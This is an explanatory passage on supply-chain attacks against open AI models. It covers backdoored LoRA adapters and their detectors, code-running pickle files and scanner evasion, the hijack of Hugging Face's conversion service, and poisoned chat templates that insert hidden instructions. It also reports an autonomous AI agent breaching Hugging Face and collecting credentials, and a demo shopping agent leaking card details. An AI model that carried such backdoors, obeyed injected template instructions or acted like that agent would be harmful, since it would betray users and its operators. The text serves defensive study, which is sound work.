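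### Two adapters together

Some integrators combine adapters, for example one for insurance vocabulary and one for a friendly tone. Adding both to a matrix gives:

W' = W + (α₁/r₁)B₁A₁ + (α₂/r₂)B₂A₂

Combining two adapters adds their corrections together, but the effect on the model's behaviour is not the sum of their separate effects. For example, a model might stop giving warnings about medicines once some internal score goes above 5. One adapter raises the score from 0 to 3, and another raises it from 0 to 4. Each passes its tests alone, but together they raise the score to 7 and the warnings disappear.

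Some merging methods also create something new. They add the thin matrices before multiplying them, which gives (leaving out the scaling):

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

Neither adapter contains the last two terms, so nobody who tested them separately could have seen their effect.

An attacker can use such interactions deliberately. *LoRango* (2026) describes backdoors in image-generating models that need two particular adapters to be loaded together, and argues that audits should cover combinations. Auditing combinations would be a lot of work for a hub. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports 848 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone on Hugging Face in May 2025, which makes 359,128 possible pairs. An integrator has much less work because it only has to test the combinations it uses.

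### Backdoors that researchers have planted

Attackers have a practical reason to prefer adapters to whole models. Few people would download a complete language model from an unknown account when they can get one from Meta or Alibaba. Adapters have no equally established suppliers, and trying one takes almost no effort. A search for "LoRA" on Hugging Face in 2025 returned more than 36,000 results.

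Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could infect many adapters cheaply. They trained an adapter that contained only a backdoor, then merged it with existing adapters for other jobs without any further training. The backdoors made the model ignore its safety training, answer negatively or refuse to help. These are the averages for their recommended method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

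| Adapter's job | Task score, clean adapter | Task score after merging | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 87.5% | 84.7% | 95.8% |
| Medical exam questions | 65.0% | 62.5% | 98.1% |
| Programming | 43.7% | 34.0% | 99.6% |

Few users would notice the loss on medical questions, but the programming adapter lost more than a fifth of its score, so a buyer who compared it with the original would have reason to be suspicious. *JailbreakLoRA*, which studies a similar attack, also describes how difficult it is to plant a backdoor while keeping an adapter good at several tasks. Results also varied between models, and on Mistral-7B, with another type of trigger, the method succeeded only 73% of the time in reasoning adapters.

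In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) took six real adapters from Hugging Face. They had no access to the original training data, so they used a language model to write sample inputs for each adapter's task. They then trained a heavily poisoned copy of each adapter and blended it with the clean one, keeping the clean version of the parts that mattered most for its normal task.

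| Adapter's job | Task score before | Task score after | Misbehaves with trigger | Misbehaves without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether content is safe | 0.931 | 0.954 | 82% | 7% |
| General chat | 0.830 | 0.816 | 78% | 35% |
| Masking personal information | 0.957 | 0.963 | 77% | 18% |
| Medical questions | 0.649 | 0.643 | 67% | 34% |
| Russian satirical news (lower score is better) | 2.33 | 2.17 | 94% | 14% |
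| Writing database queries | 0.936 | 0.931 | 94% | 26% |

The task scores use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row. Three of the six adapters scored slightly higher after the attack, so an integrator who chose the copy with the highest score might have picked the infected one.

The medical adapter is the closest to the insurer's. Its backdoor made the model recommend a certain brand of medicine when a question concerned a basketball player. The model also recommended the brand on a third of the test inputs that lacked this trigger, so an attentive tester might have noticed it coming up too often. The researchers regard such false alarms as a weakness, and their method reduced them by 50–70% compared with earlier attacks on the first four adapters.

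Attackers can plant a backdoor in an adapter with little poisoned data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to recognise prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a model ignore its instructions. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones. In the test, the adapter classified every harmful prompt as harmless if the prompt began by citing section 3.2 of RFC 8472, an internet standard. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 95.7%, the same as that of a clean adapter.

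Lelle then tried other phrases. With 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, but citations of other standards in the same format triggered it only 17% of the time. The adapter had learned to react to the token "RFC", not to technical citations. A tester who tried a few official-sounding references but no RFC could easily miss the backdoor.

It was also hard to predict what an adapter would learn. A small Llama model trained on the same trigger reacted to the word "per" at the start of the citation instead. A larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, was easier to corrupt. With 15 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 31% for the smaller one.

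Image models can be attacked in a similar way. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, made adapters that make a model draw a car when the user asks for "a car", but a cat when the user asks for "a cool car". Training on poisoned examples alone succeeded only about 5% of the time, because the two phrases mean nearly the same thing and are hard for a small adapter to separate. A method that moved the model's internal representation of the trigger towards "cat" succeeded 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 99.6% on the larger SDXL 1.0.

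The infected adapters made normal pictures almost as well as clean adapters did. They scored 31.4 and 32.0 on a standard measure of how well an image matches its description, while the clean ones scored 32.4 and 32.6.

Other published attacks have failed when researchers tried them in other settings. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues tested backdoors that attackers plant in one language and trigger in another. They failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, although earlier work had reported near-perfect results on larger models.

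### Inspecting an adapter's weights

An adapter's small size should make it easier to inspect than a whole model. *PEFTGuard* (2024) presents a classifier trained to detect infected adapters from their weights. Its accuracy on adapters for Llama-2-7B was between 98.3% and 100%, depending on the attack.

Chen and colleagues tested PEFTGuard against their own attack on four of the six adapters. It labelled every adapter clean, including all the infected versions. They think blending clean and poisoned weights removed the pattern PEFTGuard looks for.

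Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, took a simpler approach. They calculated five statistics about the correction to each of four matrices in one layer, such as the correction's overall size and whether a single direction dominates it. A standard statistical model used these 20 numbers to classify each adapter as clean or infected. They trained a separate detector for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and all three classified 50 clean and 50 infected adapters without a mistake.

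The test was fairly easy because it used only two simple triggers and did not include attackers who try to evade the detector. Fifty clean adapters are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate that would matter on a hub. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the 50, yet it would wrongly flag about 1,800 of 36,000 adapters.

A bigger problem may be that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector examines only the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens. Each layer of a language model also has feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. When Liu and colleagues removed the feed-forward part of one of their backdoor adapters, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to zero. Lelle also traced a backdoor mainly to feed-forward matrices. A detector that examines only attention matrices could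 probably miss adapters like these.

Lelle's results also conflict with the idea that infected adapters share one recognisable pattern. Measures of whether a single direction dominates the correction did little better than chance at identifying them. But measuring how much the size of the correction varies between matrices perfectly separated 30 infected adapters from 4 clean ones on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. This measure was much less reliable on the 7-billion-parameter model, because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the poison did.

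The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold set for rank 16 caught no infected adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A user can read the rank in the settings file and choose another threshold, but someone must first train clean and infected adapters of that rank to find the right threshold.

### Watching how an adapter behaves

Lelle's other detector puts 21 phrases in front of known harmful prompts and checks whether any phrase makes the adapter change its verdict. When the list included RFC citations, the detector caught all 30 infected adapters and cleared all 4 clean ones, even without the exact trigger in the list. When Lelle removed every RFC citation, the detector still caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the statistic used. The adapters it missed had relatively weak backdoors.

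The thresholds also worked on the larger Qwen model without adjustment, which makes this approach more promising than Lelle's weight statistic. But four clean adapters are very few for setting a threshold. And when Lelle trained adapters on a longer trigger made of common words, one of the detector's two statistics failed completely unless the list contained something close to the trigger. The insurer's engineers would have to guess what kind of phrase an attacker might choose.

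LLMScan, which Chen and colleagues also tested, runs the model and analyzes its internal calculations. It detected 72% and 89% of infected adapters when the trigger was a fixed sentence, but only 22% and 25% when it was a topic such as basketball players. Topic triggers are more worrying for the insurer because members could mention the topic by chance.

A monitor can also look for triggers while the assistant is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes one that watches the few numbers *A* passes to *B* and rejects an input if they spike unusually. In tests on a standard set of backdoors, it blocked 98.49% of attacks while watching only 5% of the places where the adapter connects to the model. It works only if the adapter is kept separate, because a merged model no longer calculates *Ax* as a separate step. *LoRAScan* warns in its ethics section that an attacker could train an adapter to avoid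 such spikes.

### Repairing a suspect adapter

An integrator might try to use a suspect adapter safely by weakening any backdoor in it. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares how the base model and the adapted model internally represent harmful and harmless requests. In each model, the difference between these representations gives a "refusal direction", which backdoored adapters tend to shift. While the adapted model runs, LoRA-Patch adds numbers to its later layers to move this direction back towards the base model's. Making a patch takes less than 20 seconds and requires no knowledge of the trigger.

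They tested five backdoor attacks on each of three models:

| Base model | Attack success without patch | With patch | Accuracy on maths problems without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

This is a real improvement with little loss of accuracy, but the trigger still works 39% to 50% of the time, and an attacker whose first attempt failed could try again. More training on clean examples, which an engineer might expect to remove a backdoor, changed the average success rate by less than two percentage points.

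LoRA-Patch also needs a base model that already refuses harmful requests. If the insurer's base model never had safety training, the patch may have no reliable refusals to restore. The experiments covered backdoors that switch refusals off, so they give little reason to expect a patch to stop an adapter from promoting a brand of medicine.

### Adapters outside the laboratory

Researchers built all the backdoors in these experiments themselves, so the results show what an attacker could do to a public adapter, but not how many adapters on a hub are infected. Counting them would require a reliable detector. Victims of a successful backdoor also have little to report, because the adapter works well and most users never enter the trigger.

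Makers of third-party adapters have almost no legal duty to test what they upload. Hubs do little to make up for this, since their malware scans don't test how an adapter behaves. Chen and colleagues write that people can upload adapters without systematic review, and that no recognised body certifies them. Lyu and colleagues find that the main model-sharing communities generally lack backdoor checks for adapters.

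Lelle's weight statistic takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor, so a hub could run it on 36,000 adapters in about ten hours. Computing time therefore doesn't explain the lack of screening. A hub would also need a separate calibration for each base model and rank, someone to investigate every flagged adapter, and a plan for statistics that stop working on larger models.

Some adapters on Hugging Face are harmful by design, and their makers say so. The collection *sdf_can_detangle_em* holds research adapters for two Qwen models. Its makers trained some of them on risky financial advice to study how training on bad examples in one area can make a model misbehave more widely. On the collection's page, they call these adapters "intentionally misaligned" and warn against deploying them. An engineer who copies an adapter's name into a server command without opening the page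 may never see the warning.

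## Weight files that can run code when loaded

The insurer's adapter could do harm before it changed any answers, because the stranger saved it as a pickle file, which can run code when loaded. Researchers built the backdoored adapters described above themselves, but malicious pickle files have been found on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites an earlier search that found 91 malicious models there. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all malicious models on the hub use pickle. Some of these files stole login credentials, and others opened a connection that let an attacker control the machine.

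### How a pickle file rebuilds an object

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Python has a small built-in program, the pickle machine, that carries them out in order. The machine keeps its unfinished work on a stack, a pile of values to which it adds and removes items at the top. To rebuild a date, a simplified file might contain these instructions:

1. Import the function `date` from Python's `datetime` module and put it on the stack.
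2. Put the numbers 2026, 12 and 5 on the stack.
3. Group the three numbers into one set of arguments.
4. Take the function and the arguments off the stack, call the function with those arguments, and put the result on the stack.
5. Stop, and return whatever is on top of the stack.

The result is a date object for 5 December 2026. But the function's name in step 1 is text, and whoever writes the file chooses it. If the file named `print` instead and supplied the word "hello", loading it would print "hello" on the screen. The pickle machine will import any function that Python can find on the computer, without checking whether it has anything to do with dates or models. Python comes with functions that delete files and run system commands.

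Pickle's ability to call functions during loading also makes it convenient. Programmers can save almost any Python object because each type of object can name the function that rebuilds it. For example, a model library might name a function that reads a table of weights from disk. Banning all function calls would break many ordinary models as well as malicious ones.

Pickle instructions run in order and can't branch, but this hardly limits an attacker, because a single call to a function that runs Python source code can start a program of any length.

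The call runs while the file is loading, with the permissions of the program that loads it. Later instructions can still rebuild a working adapter, so the insurer's test questions could not have revealed the theft of its claims database. Some inference servers also accept pickled messages over a network, which creates the same danger without a model file.

Researchers have publicised this problem since 2011, and Python's documentation warns users never to load pickle data from a source they don't trust.

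### What a safetensors file contains

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a way to share weights without the risk of running code. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) describes the format's layout. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which is structured text listing the name, number type, dimensions and position of each table of numbers in the file. The rest of the file contains the numbers themselves.

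Take the thin matrix *A* from a rank-16 adapter, with 16 rows, 4,096 columns and two bytes per number:

16 × 4,096 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

If this matrix comes first, its header entry gives those dimensions and places it between bytes 0 and 131,072 of the data. The loading program copies those bytes into memory and moves on to the next table. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker cannot add one to the file.

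The program that reads the file could still have faults. In March 2023, two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week examining the safetensors library. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten problems, none rated high severity.

The most notable finding of the safetensors audit was that anyone could add extra data to the end of a file without making it invalid. The auditors used this to build files that one program could open as a harmless safetensors model and another as a backdoored Keras model. Hugging Face changed the library to reject files with extra data at the end.

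The rules also didn't cover headers that listed the same name twice. Hugging Face's library rejected such files, but other programs kept either the first entry or the last, so two programs could load different weights from the same file. Hugging Face clarified the documentation, but that helps only if the people who write other loaders follow it.

Keras and Skops, two other frameworks that promised safe loading, have done worse. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in them, each of which let a file run code during loading. Both frameworks had based their security claims on storing models as data.

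Even a perfect safetensors loader doesn't check how the model behaves. A safetensors file could hold the weights of PoisonGPT, which makes a false claim about the Moon landing, or an adapter that recommends a brand of medicine whenever someone mentions basketball. The file also doesn't include the code that turns the weights into a working model. That code usually comes from a standard library, but sometimes it comes from the same unknown publisher as the weights.

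### How much pickle remains

Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads at ten points over about two years. At the last point, in March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories still contained pickle files, and 21% had models only in that format. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel had published more than 500 of the pickle-only models between them.

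*PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) reports that monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the period. This increase needs careful interpretation because the number of repositories in the sample also grew about sevenfold, from 2,296 to 16,661. In addition, about 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion downloads were of repositories that also offered safetensors, so many of those users may never have loaded the pickle copy. The other 400 million or so were of repositories that did not offer safetensors.

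Pickle appears to be less common in newer repositories. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, again with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and found 9,544 pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the earlier study also counted old repositories. Together they suggest that most people who publish a popular model now avoid pickle, while many older pickle files remain in use. Still, OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM had published some of the newer pickle files, and the most popular had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

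Hugging Face's own scanner had results for 8,859 of the 9,544 files:

| Hugging Face's label | Files | Share of scanned files |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a common Python function that attackers also use. They also found nothing malicious in the 685 pickle files for which the hub had no result. An engineer who sees "caution" on a third of all files will probably soon ignore it.

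The main weights of language models now often come in a format that can't run code when loaded. Kellas and colleagues note that Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all released in safetensors. But people who fine-tune these models sometimes also upload a pickle file that records their training settings. An adapter with safe weights can therefore come with a file that could run code if someone loaded it to see how the adapter was trained.

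### Why developers keep the old files

Hugging Face built a service that converts a model to safetensors and sends the new file to the repository's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. Anyone can ask the service to convert the model in any public repository.

Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that predated safetensors and were still active in 2024. When owners added a safetensors file, it came from this service 95.7% of the time, so few seem to have switched on their own. Of the repositories that used the service, 98.7% also kept their old files, so software that specifies the old filename still loads the old file.

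Most owners did not accept the new file. Of about 43,600 pull requests, 83.5% were still open and only 13.9% had been accepted. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Hugging Face's staff accepted 93% of the requests in their own repositories.

To find out why owners hesitated, the researchers read the 27 pull requests with at least two comments from people. Many owners wanted to make sure the converted model still behaved like the original, and some reported files that crashed on loading or gave worse results. One user thought the main reason to switch was that safetensors loads faster, and speed may persuade more people to switch than security does. These 27 discussions don't show why owners ignored tens of thousands of requests, and many owners may not have looked at them.

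### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

PyTorch, the library behind most of these files, has a restricted mode that loads pickle more safely. The pickle machine works as before but checks each function against a short list of permitted ones before importing it, and loading stops with an error if the function isn't on the list. This mode has been the default since version 2.6.

The stranger's adapter should load easily in the restricted mode, since it needs only some names and tables of numbers, but some other models need more. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models and found that 15.4% contained at least one model the restricted mode would refuse. Text models seem to cause fewer problems. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested 3,000 popular text-generation models and found that the restricted mode refused only 54.

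When the mode blocks a harmless model, people tend to switch the mode off. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, switched it off in the library's own code because flair's models need functions that aren't on the list. Anyone who loads a model through flair loses the protection, perhaps without knowing it. One flair model with more than a million downloads also triggers a warning from Hugging Face's scanner. Kellas and colleagues established that it was harmless only by reviewing its instructions and then reading flair's source code, which few users will do.

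In April 2025, Ji'an Zhou reported that a file could run code even with PyTorch's restricted loading mode turned on. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe, as Zhou points out in the advisory that Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces. Careful users had turned it on for protection and were still exposed. The flaw affects version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6 fixed it.

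Pradhan and colleagues found another way around the restricted mode. The victim first installs a tampered software package, which replaces a permitted function with a malicious one of the same name. The restricted mode allows the malicious function because its name is permitted, and it blocked only 39 of 1,000 such models. The attack is less significant than that number suggests, because someone who can get a victim to install a malicious package can usually run code on the machine anyway. But model pages sometimes ask users to install packages. Among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, 31 had a file listing packages to install.

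### Telling bad files from good ones

Most scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and check the functions named there against a list. ModelScan uses a list of forbidden functions, but nobody can list every dangerous function in every library. Fickling flags any function that isn't on a list of permitted ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines both kinds of list. ModelTracer instead loads the file and monitors what it does, which is safe only on an isolated machine.

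PickleBall, the tool Kellas and colleagues built, generates a separate list of allowed functions for each model library by analyzing the library's source code to find which functions a genuine model could need. A model made with flair can then use flair's functions, but not one that runs system commands. Generating a list takes about 14 seconds and only needs to be repeated when the library changes.

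PickleBall sometimes misses functions that a genuine model needs, because Python programs can add parts to an object after creating it. It still loads the model if the model never uses the missed functions, but it loaded only 15 of 51 models from one popular image-recognition library. PickleBall also works only when the library a model came from is known. An attacker could in theory do harm by combining permitted functions, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

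DITTO, from Qin and colleagues, looks at how a file uses a function. A harmless image model may use Python's `getattr` function to fetch one of its own components, while a malicious file might use it to reach a system command, and a scanner that checks only names has to treat both files alike. DITTO steps through the file's instructions but records risky calls instead of making them. It then removes the routine steps and has a language model judge whether the rest look like part of rebuilding a model.

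In 2025, Kellas and colleagues tested four tools on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. In 2026, Qin and colleagues tested four tools on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, reusing most of the earlier collection.

| Tool | Basis for its decision | Malicious files missed, 2025 | Harmless files rejected, 2025 | Malicious files missed, 2026 | Harmless files rejected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
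| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 10.7% | 6.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | – | – | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Permitted functions | – | – | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelTracer | Behaviour during loading | 47.6% | 0% | – | – |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | Permitted functions | 0% | 37.7% | – | – |
| PickleBall | Permitted functions for each library | 0% | 20.2% | – | – |
| DITTO | Use of each function | – | – | 0% | 0.7% |

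The 2026 rates leave out files that a tool couldn't read. This makes ModelScan look better than it should, because it failed to read about a fifth of the files. The restricted mode looks worse here than it did with text models because Kellas and colleagues deliberately chose libraries with unusual objects.

False alarms matter a great deal because malicious files are rare. Suppose that 10 of the 9,544 pickle files in the DITTO survey were malicious. At the rates in the table, the false alarms would be:

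PickleScan: 9,534 × 28.7% ≈ 2,736

DITTO: 9,534 × 0.7% ≈ 67

Someone could investigate 67 files in a few days, but hardly anyone would work through 2,736 to find ten.

DITTO's results depend heavily on which language model judges the files. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default DeepSeek model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that only did something trivial such as printing a message. With a small Gemini model, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also hide text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood this in a preliminary test, but a more determined attempt might succeed. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, compared with about a fifth of a second for the older scanners.

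### Files designed to pass a scan

These error rates come mostly from tests on attacks that somebody had already caught or published. An attacker can download the same open-source scanners and keep changing a file until it passes.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 routes by which ordinary software ends up loading a pickle file, and the scanners missed 19 of them. It also found 133 functions in existing libraries that an attacker could misuse, up to 89% of which got past even the best scanner. Qin and colleagues later tried seven of the study's example files on ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling, and none could read any of them.

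Scanners can miss malicious pickle files partly because pickle has no official specification. Python includes two programs that load pickle files and a third that only lists their instructions, and scanners such as PickleScan and ModelScan rely on the third. If the third program reads a file differently from the program that later loads it, the scanner may approve instructions that never run and miss the ones that do. Applegate and Kellas generated random pickle files and compared how the three programs handled them. They found 14 differences, four of which could help a malicious file get past a scanner. Python's developers had released six fixes by the time the study came out.

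Pradhan and colleagues used three kinds of attack to insert malicious code into 3,000 copies of harmless models. The open-source versions of PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of them. Fickling caught all 3,000, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models. ModelTracer did best, catching 2,681 of the malicious copies with no false alarms, although it had missed nearly half the malicious files in the 2025 test.

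PickleScan's complete failure is hard to reconcile with its perfect score in the DITTO study. The attacks were different, and Qin and colleagues also seem to have counted warnings about unfamiliar functions as detections, which would explain both the perfect score and the many false alarms.

Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded examples of their attacks to four websites. On Hugging Face, one of five scanners flagged two of the three kinds of attack, and none flagged the third, which relies on the tampered package. GitHub and the Chinese hub ModelScope had no scanner for model files, and OpenCSG had one but didn't scan the uploads.

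### The conversion service that attackers could hijack

A program normally has to load a pickle file to convert it to a safer format. Hugging Face's conversion service loaded files without restrictions, so a malicious model could run code on the machine converting it.

Dahlgren and colleagues had pointed out the danger in their 2023 audit. The conversion program's documentation called the new file "safe in the sense that no arbitrary code can be put into it". That was true, but the documentation didn't warn that opening the old file could run code. The auditors described how an attacker could upload a malicious model and run code on the hub when the program converted it. They didn't know whether Hugging Face was using the program on its website, so they left the severity undetermined. They recommended adding a warning in the short term and, in the longer term, restricting loading or removing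 the program.

Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and the auditors marked the problem as resolved. These safeguards might have been enough for an engineer running the program on her own computer, but the website ran the same code automatically, without requiring anyone to read the warning.

In February 2024, more than nine months after the final audit report, the security company HiddenLayer published *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, which describes how its researchers built a model that ran their code during conversion. They first tried it on a private copy of the service, then got the live service's machine to contact a server outside Hugging Face.

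That machine also held the password-like token of the bot that sends the pull requests. An attacker with the token could have proposed changes to any repository on the hub under the name of an official Hugging Face account. HiddenLayer's researchers say they did not take the token. In their own test environment, they found that changes to a running program remained after a user refreshed the page. They concluded that one malicious upload could have let an attacker alter every model that other people converted afterwards.

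Such an altered model would have arrived as a valid safetensors file that ran no code and passed every malware scan, even if the attacker had replaced the weights with those of a backdoored model. Owners would also have had little reason to be suspicious, because the bot had made 42,657 contributions by then. One Google repository, whose model had 3.8 million downloads in a month, had accepted the bot's file but rejected someone else's edit to its description page.

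HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems and so benefits from alarming findings, found no evidence that anyone had abused the service but couldn't rule it out. It told Hugging Face about the flaw before publishing. Casey and colleagues noticed an unusual burst of 131 conversions on 27 March 2024 and guessed that it followed the release of a repaired version, though they found no firm evidence.

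A hub faces the same kind of risk when its own machines process files that strangers upload. In July 2026, attackers got into Hugging Face's systems through features that ran code from datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent carried out the attack, collecting credentials and spreading through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. The company has since closed the route the agent used and replaced the affected credentials.

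## Templates and code packaged with the weights

Suppose the insurer's engineers delete the pickle file and persuade the stranger to send the same adapter in safetensors, a format that can't run code. They still have the chat template from his page and the tokenizer and configuration files that came with the base model. Some models also include Python programs. Any of these can change what the assistant says or what happens on the insurer's machine, even if every weight is exactly as its developer published it.

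### What each file can change

| File | Normal job | What a bad copy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Turns the conversation into the text the model reads | Add instructions that neither the member nor the insurer wrote |
| Tokenizer files | Convert text to numbers and back | Swap one word for another |
| Configuration | Describes the model's layers and the code that builds them | Point the loading program to an attacker's code |
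| Custom Python code | Builds models that standard libraries don't support | Anything the person loading the model is allowed to do |

If someone swapped the token numbers for "daily" and "hourly" in the insurer's tokenizer files, the model could correctly choose the token for "daily" in a sentence about painkillers, and the member would read "hourly". Careful testers would probably notice such a crude change, but not by comparing the weights with the originals.

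These files can also cause harm without an attacker. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* cites earlier work on a problem called ChatBug, in which a template that doesn't match the format used in training leads a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. An engineer who copies the wrong template from a search result could therefore weaken the model's refusals and make its answers worse.

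### How a template adds text that nobody sees

Most chat templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops. In simplified form, the insurer's template works like this:

1. Write the marker that opens a system message, then the insurer's standing instruction.
2. For each message in the conversation, write a marker for the speaker and then the message.
3. Write the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

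The server runs the template before every reply. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a condition that inserts another instruction above the insurer's when the latest message contains a certain phrase. This takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

Let *m* be the conversation, *T* the original template, *τ* the trigger phrase and *π* the attacker's instruction. The altered template *T′* produces:

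T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as before, so ordinary test questions would not reveal the backdoor.

The chat window shows only the messages, so the member doesn't see the added instruction. A filter that checks her message for manipulation misses it too, because the template adds it separately. Developers train models to give system messages a high priority, so the model treats the attacker's instruction much as it would one from the insurer.

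In 2024, a researcher showed that templates could also run arbitrary code on computers using llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models. The developers fixed this by restricting what a template could do. The restriction doesn't stop templates from adding hidden instructions, because they are designed to add text.

### Tests on eighteen models

For *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they asked each model 500 factual questions using both a clean and a poisoned template, each with and without the trigger phrase. A second experiment tested whether a template could make a model include an attacker's web address in its answers.

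| Attacker's aim | Trigger phrase | Clean template, no trigger | Poisoned template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to factual questions | "please answer precisely" | 89.6% correct | 14.8% correct |
| A visible web address | "include references if relevant" | 0% of answers | 90% of answers |
| An address hidden in the page's code | The same | 0% | 81% |
| An address in encoded form | The same | 0% | 67% |

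Neither the phrase nor the poisoned template had much effect alone. On average, accuracy moved by less than two percentage points.

The wrong answers were also believable. When the researchers asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model with a poisoned template answered a doctor, but the correct answer was a priest. If the insurer's template had the same backdoor, a member who asked for a precise answer about her dose would be more likely to get a wrong one.

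A more capable model may offer less protection. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answered only 0.2% of the questions correctly when triggered. In the tests, models that followed instructions more faithfully were easier to exploit, although the researchers did not show that one causes the other.

Changing the server software wouldn't help much. In repeat tests with three models on four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), the attack's success rate differed by less than 5% on average across the engines. All four engines run the template before the model receives any input.

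The consequences are worse for agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser. In one demonstration, a shopping agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server at checkout, then completed the purchase normally. This happened in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it. In another demonstration, when the developer asked a programming agent to make an app "production ready", it added a link to malicious code in all five trials.

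On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen's lower figure may not mean that it is safer, because its reasoning often ran out of space or covered only the user's task. On another benchmark, one defence reduced the attack's success rate against Mistral from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks.

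*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack on models that classify text, in which the template adds the backdoor instruction to the system prompt. Neither attack requires training, so both take far less effort than poisoning an adapter.

Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning when the Pillar and Fujitsu researchers uploaded their poisoned files, which they later removed. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the study came out. A scanner could look for templates that add a system instruction when a user's message contains a certain phrase, but an attacker could evade it by encoding the phrase or splitting up the condition.

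Banning conditional logic in templates would break legitimate features such as tool use. Templates can also make a model safer. Adding safety instructions to both the template and the system prompt raised refusals of jailbreak attempts by an average of 12.5%, with no refusals of harmless questions. The researchers therefore recommend controlling who writes a template and recording where it came from, which seems more sensible than limiting what templates can do.

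### Spare room in a GGUF file

A GGUF file begins with a header and a table of metadata, which includes the chat template. Another table gives the position of each block of weights, and the weights come last. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of the file that these tables point to.

Anyone can add a program after the last weight in a GGUF file without affecting how the model loads or answers, because loaders ignore the extra data and give no warning. The safetensors library now rejects files with data added there.

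A virus scan might not find it either, because Hugging Face scans only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). A model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter.

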